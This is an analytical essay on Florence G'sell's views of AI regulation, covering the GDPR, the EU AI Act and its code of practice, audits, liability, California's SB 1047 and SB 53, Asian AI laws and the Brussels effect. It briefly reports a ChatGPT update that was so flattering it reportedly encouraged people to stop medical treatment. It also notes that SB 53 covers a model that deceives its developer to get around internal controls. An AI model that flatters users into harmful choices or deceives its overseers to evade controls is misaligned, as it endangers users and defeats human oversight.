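Personal data must also be accurate. Language models produce probable text, which is sometimes false, and developers cannot correct every error in advance. One man complained that ChatGPT kept getting his date of birth wrong. OpenAI replied that it could effectively fix this only by blocking all personal data about him, which it considered an unjustified limit on access to information about a public figure.

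Finally, people can ask a company to erase their data. Once a developer has trained a model on that data, complying would in practice mean replacing the model with a new one trained without it. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, but the developer must first find the data. Authorities disagree about whether trained models contain personal data at all. Hamburg's privacy authority argued in July 2024 that they do not, while the European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that some do.

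G'sell concludes that compliance with the accuracy rule "appears unattainable". This may be too strong, since the GDPR requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct errors, and a regulator could decide that filters and warnings are reasonable. The right to erasure supports her argument better, because it requires a result that developers cannot reliably deliver. National authorities have also responded differently from one another. Italy temporarily restricted ChatGPT, suspended the companion chatbot Replika and blocked the Chinese model DeepSeek, but these measures applied only in Italy.

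G'sell considers the AI Act more pragmatic, because the AI Office can draw on a panel of independent scientists and a forum of stakeholders to keep its standards up to date with the technology. But she doubts that such mechanisms alone can keep laws from becoming outdated, and asks whether soft law and self-regulation might suit very complex technologies better.

G'sell does not consider whether a code that the EU can revise without new legislation would avoid the GDPR's problems, but her examples suggest that it would avoid only some of them. If researchers find a better way to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, the drafters can add it to the next version of the code. The AI Office expects to review the code at least every two years, which is slow for AI but much faster than amending a regulation. The Commission also enforces the model rules for the whole EU, so developers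 should not face the national differences that G'sell describes under the GDPR.

However, the GDPR's main problems are in the statute itself. New guidance from the European Data Protection Board would not make it any easier to erase one person's data from a trained model. Similarly, a new code cannot change the Act's research exemption or its definition of systemic risk. In practice, revising the code also requires the companies' cooperation. A developer that signed in 2025 can decline to sign a stricter version, and the Commission would then have to assess that company's own methods or impose common rules.

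### Audits before release

In the June 2026 interview with Renaissance Numérique, G'sell called for independent audits before AI products reach the market, because checking "cannot be left to the people who develop these systems". Her example was an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that, in her account, it encouraged people to stop their medical treatment. She wants the auditors to examine how the developer built, tested and checked such a product before releasing it.

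The Act does not require independent outside evaluation of general-purpose models. Article 55 makes the provider responsible for evaluating its own model, and the AI Office may evaluate it too, but a developer does not need anyone's approval to release it. Under the code, which goes further, signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test systemic-risk models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find qualified evaluators. During the drafting, industry lobbyists objected that compulsory outside assessments would contradict the Act's risk-based approach and might expose trade secrets. The Commission seems to take external evaluation seriously, since it asked about it in its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

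Even so, the code falls short of what G'sell wants. The outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, but she also wants an audit of the process behind it. The tests could miss excessive flattery, her own example, because a developer might not regard it as a systemic risk. And the company still decides, after seeing the results, whether to release the model.

Her position on audits is consistent with her interest in soft law a year earlier if companies have some freedom in how they make a model safe but not in judging whether they succeeded. The shortage of experts she described in 2024 would still make audits difficult, since auditors and regulators would be competing with developers to hire the same people.

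### Liability and insurance

If governments will not impose duties in advance, G'sell wants developers to know that they may have to pay for harm afterwards. She mentioned seven complaints against OpenAI in California over young people who took their own lives after conversations with ChatGPT. She said such cases are difficult because a chatbot's answers depend partly on what the user writes, which makes it hard to call a particular answer "defective" in the legal sense. She wants courts to examine how the company developed, tested and released the model, as an auditor would.

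Neither the AI Act nor the code sets out when a victim can claim compensation. The EU planned to address this with two directives, which G'sell covered in her 2024 overview. The new Product Liability Directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, so a victim need not prove that the maker was at fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive, a court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one.

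The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have covered claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* notes that the EU withdrew the proposal in early 2025.

The loss matters most for harms that product liability doesn't cover. Someone physically injured by a chatbot's advice may have a claim under the new directive. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool doesn't have one, because the directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data but not for discrimination. The applicant has to rely on national law and may find it hard to prove what went wrong inside the system.

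G'sell calls insurance "the crux of the matter". If an insurer refuses to cover a model that no independent auditor has tested, a developer that wants cover has to arrange an audit even if the law does not require one. The Act and the code do not require developers to buy insurance, so this pressure only affects those that want it. She acknowledges that the largest developers are rich enough to do without conventional insurance, and these are mostly the companies whose models pose systemic risk. Insurers would have more influence over the smaller firms that build products on those models. If enough of these firms could get cover only for products built on audited models, they might push the large developers to accept audits as a condition of doing business.

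That would require insurers to price the risk. G'sell says that some consider hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, completely uninsurable because past data do not reliably predict how a model will behave, while others are willing to try. She says her own research on the question is at an early stage.

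## The Act's influence abroad: California, Asia and the Brussels effect

G'sell turned to liability and insurance partly because American politicians show little interest in imposing duties on AI developers in advance. California is the main exception. G'sell had called SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most advanced models, perhaps the most significant state proposal. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A month later, *California's SB1047 vs EU AI Act* (G'sell, Gillman and Ayyar, 2024) compared the bill with the European law. Gillman and Ayyar had both worked on G'sell's 2024 report.

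### California's two bills

SB 1047's counterpart in the Act is the upper tier of the rules for general-purpose models, and the bill had little in common with the Act's four risk levels. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, with no cost test. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is therefore above the EU threshold and would have been below California's. Euronews (2024) pointed out that no existing model was covered when the bill passed.

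The bill also covered fewer harms than the AI Act. A "critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human. Comparably severe threats to public safety also counted. The bill left out discrimination and disinformation, which the AI Act's preamble lists as systemic risks. Uuk told Euronews that the EU's idea of systemic risk was broader.

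But the bill was more specific about developers' duties. They would have had to be able to shut the model down completely, write a safety protocol, undergo an annual audit by an independent assessor and report any safety incident within 72 hours. Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that cloud computing companies would have had to verify their customers' identities. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who worked on the AI Act, told Euronews that the bill seemed "a good update of the EU approach from 2023". The bill's annual audit was also closer to the pre-release audits G'sell wants than anything in the Act.

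Newsom's reasons for the veto bear on G'sell's argument about regulating the technology itself. Legal Dive reported that he wrote that a focus on large, costly models could create a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. G'sell has similar doubts about compute thresholds. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where a system would be used and whether it would make critical decisions. The Act's four levels are based on these considerations, so Newsom was criticising California for adopting only half of the European approach. In a post quoted by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, G'sell wrote that Newsom had committed to working with legislators and academics to "find the appropriate path forward".

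The result was SB 53, another Wiener bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It kept the 10^26 threshold and the idea of a safety plan but dropped the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the compulsory audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Late amendments weakened it further by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

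| | AI Act, systemic-risk tier | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harms | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or similar | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from certain kinds of incident |
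| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty is $300 million, which is 300 times the Californian maximum for one violation. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation involving a model with $100 million of training compute.

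SB 53 requires more openness than the Act in one respect, because large developers must publish their safety frameworks, while providers under the Act mostly report to the AI Office. The incident-reporting rules are harder to rank. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Californian duty covers a model that deceives its developer to get around internal controls when this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The theft of a model's weights, however, counts only if it leads to injury. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of the European duty, which sounds stricter, legally uncertain because it depends on how regulators read the definition of a "serious incident".

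The Californian approach leaves out serious harms, such as one that G'sell described at Stanford in October 2024, on a panel with Wiener. The Stanford Daily's *Leaders in policy and tech call for balanced AI regulation* (2024) reports that she spoke of a 14-year-old in Florida who took his own life after becoming obsessed with a chatbot, and argued that his death showed the need for proactive regulation. One death, however terrible, is far below the level of harm in either bill. California addressed this danger in a separate law on companion chatbots, which Newsom signed in October 2025.

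### Lighter laws in Asia

G'sell's account of Asia comes from the interview that Renaissance Numérique published on 3 June 2026, which seems to have taken place about six months earlier. She had just returned from a trip in late 2025, and she described Donald Trump's order against state AI laws, signed on 11 December 2025, as newly issued. She also described Taiwan's AI law as a draft, which suggests that she spoke before the Taiwanese parliament passed it on 23 December.

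G'sell found Asian governments more pragmatic than European ones and more worried about risks than the people she meets in Silicon Valley. She said Japan, South Korea and Taiwan assume that American and Chinese companies will build the large foundation models and that their own companies will build applications on top, often using open Chinese models, so their regulators concentrate on applications. She described South Korea's AI Basic Act as "a real law", with a few provisions on the riskiest systems and some transparency duties. Taiwan, she said, was taking a minimalist approach.

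South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending, and requires companies to label generated content. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. G'sell's description of the law as "far less restrictive" than the European rules is fair.

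The point about applications fits South Korea less well. Its law also sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of compute, and the government put the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. In 2025 it also began funding Korean companies to build foundation models. South Korea therefore seems to be trying to develop the technology itself, though few Korean models are likely to reach the threshold soon.

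G'sell leaves Japan off her list of countries with real laws, although its parliament passed an AI law in May 2025. The omission is defensible because Japan's law promotes research and use, asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and has no penalties. Her 2024 report had noted that Japan was moving gradually towards legislation. Taiwan's law, as passed, is closer to Japan's than to Korea's. It sets out principles and requires ministries to develop risk classifications, but places few direct duties on companies.

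G'sell says China's rules mainly serve to control information, with lists of banned keywords and monitoring of what users type. She also credits China with being the only country seriously concerned about addiction to AI products, especially among children, and says Americans completely reject rules to address it. This is too strong, since California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to remind children regularly to take a break.

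### G'sell's claim about the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Companies may apply the EU's rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than several (a *de facto* effect), and other governments may copy the rules (a *de jure* effect). In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted both effects for parts of the AI Act while it was still a proposal.

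In the Renaissance Numérique interview, G'sell predicted that the AI Act would not repeat the GDPR's success abroad. One reason was American pressure, since she thought Trump was doing everything he could to dismantle European rules. The other, she said, was that the EU adopts ambitious laws and then backs down for fear of Trump's reaction, which sends "a very contradictory signal".

She made her forecast before the EU adopted the postponement and before the AI Office could enforce the model rules. Stanford University lists her course "Is the Brussels Effect Real?" for spring 2026 and spring 2027.

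### Europe's retreat

The retreat stems partly from a report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission in September 2024. Draghi argued that the EU's many technology laws held back innovation. One of his examples was the AI Act's extra duties for models above a compute threshold, which some leading models had already exceeded. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

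On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards, which were running late, and to set final deadlines in case the standards took too long. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the duties but set fixed dates instead. For uses on the Annex III list, such as hiring and credit, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Loyens & Loeff's *Artificial intelligence* therefore tells non-EU companies that most of the Act's duties will apply only in 2027 and 2028.

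G'sell attributes the delay to fear of Trump, but that is probably only part of the reason. Draghi published his criticism two months before Trump won the 2024 election. The standards were late, and many European companies had asked for more time or clearer guidance. A delay for these reasons would still have looked like weakness abroad, so her point about the signal holds even if she is wrong about the motive.

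This criticism is in some tension with G'sell's own work on the GDPR. In September 2025 she wrote that the GDPR was poorly suited to generative AI and that substantial reform seemed unlikely soon. Two months later the Commission proposed to reform it, partly by confirming that developers could rely on "legitimate interest" to train models on personal data. In the interview she counted this reform as part of the "backtracking". She could hold both views if she objects to changing course under pressure, but a law that nobody can comply with also sends a poor signal.

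The postponement also did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which Draghi had singled out and which took effect on schedule. Europe has retreated mainly on the rules tied to the four risk levels. This matters for judging G'sell's forecast because the two sets of rules could spread in different ways.

### Companies that apply EU rules everywhere

A company is most likely to follow EU rules worldwide when it cannot easily make a separate European product. The developer of a large model usually trains it once and sells it in many countries. If the developer tests whether the model can help people make biological weapons, or secures its weights better, because of Article 55, those measures also cover the model used in America and Japan. Chatham House argued in 2025 that the code of practice would be valuable for global governance. Developers applying the code to models they sell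 worldwide is the most plausible way for that to happen, since most leading American developers have signed it.

The hiring tool from the earlier example is easier to split by region, since its maker can build logging and human oversight into the European version and sell a simpler one elsewhere. Some companies might still prefer a single version, but no one can yet observe whether they do because the high-risk duties have not begun.

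Even model developers can sometimes treat Europe separately. Meta refused to sign the code, and in 2024 it withheld image-processing Llama models from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. A company that leaves the European market, or enters it late, has no reason to apply EU rules elsewhere.

It is also hard to show that the EU caused a particular safety practice. Anthropic published a framework for managing severe risks in September 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the Act, and other large developers followed. The code and SB 53 both build on this practice. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that SB 53 in effect sets a national standard, because companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states, and that it could become a template abroad. The same reasoning underlies the Brussels effect. If a developer writes one framework to satisfy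 both the Act and SB 53, it may be impossible to tell which law influenced it.

The clearest evidence of a Brussels effect would be a developer applying a commitment from the code that goes beyond California's law, such as outside evaluation, to a model it sells only in the United States. So far, there is more reason to expect the model rules to have this effect than proof that they have.

### Governments that copy EU rules

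Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes foreign legislatures copying the Act from the Act applying directly to companies abroad. A Korean company that follows the Act because it sells software in Germany is obeying German and European law, whether or not the Korean parliament approves of the Act. The article gives Chile as an example of copying. Brazil's Senate also passed a bill with EU-style risk categories in December 2024, and a year later Vietnam adopted a law that sorts AI systems by risk.

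The argument that US states were importing EU-style rules rests mainly on Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. The law covers high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit. The National Law Review notes that, like the AI Act, it divides duties between the companies that develop a system and those that deploy it. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025. Colorado postponed its own law in August 2025, three months before the European Commission proposed a similar delay in the EU.

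SB 1047 and SB 53 are weaker evidence of copying. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the American compute thresholds to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued before EU negotiators settled on 10^25. Zenner may be right that SB 1047 improved on the European approach, but its drafters already had an American model. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine writes that many people expected the AI Act to inspire other laws, as the GDPR had, and that California had again followed the EU. But Fine sees few similarities beyond that.

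In *Empires of Exceptionalism*, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano go further than G'sell, arguing that the Act reflects Europe's particular needs and cannot be translated to other jurisdictions. Their example is SB 1047, but that bill left out the Act's four risk levels, so its failure shows little about whether another country could adopt them. Chile's legislators evidently thought their country could.

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an August 2025 article, argued that it was too soon to tell from the evidence whether the Act had set the world standard. More laws exist now, but most are too new for anyone to tell what they borrowed and whether it works. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* predicts that the Act will be influential, but less so than the GDPR because it faces more competition as a template. This more modest prediction fits the record better than G'sell's flat denial.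 Governments can also look to California, South Korea or Japan, or to the principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. G'sell's own report found that those principles had strongly influenced most international initiatives on AI.

Her comparison with the GDPR is the stronger part of her claim. More than a dozen American states have passed comprehensive privacy laws since 2018, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), but the AI Act's risk levels have not spread in the same way. The postponement makes them harder to recommend, because governments that want to copy them cannot yet see how they work in practice. South Korea's duties for high-impact systems took effect in January 2026, nearly two years before the European duties for hiring and credit are due to begin.
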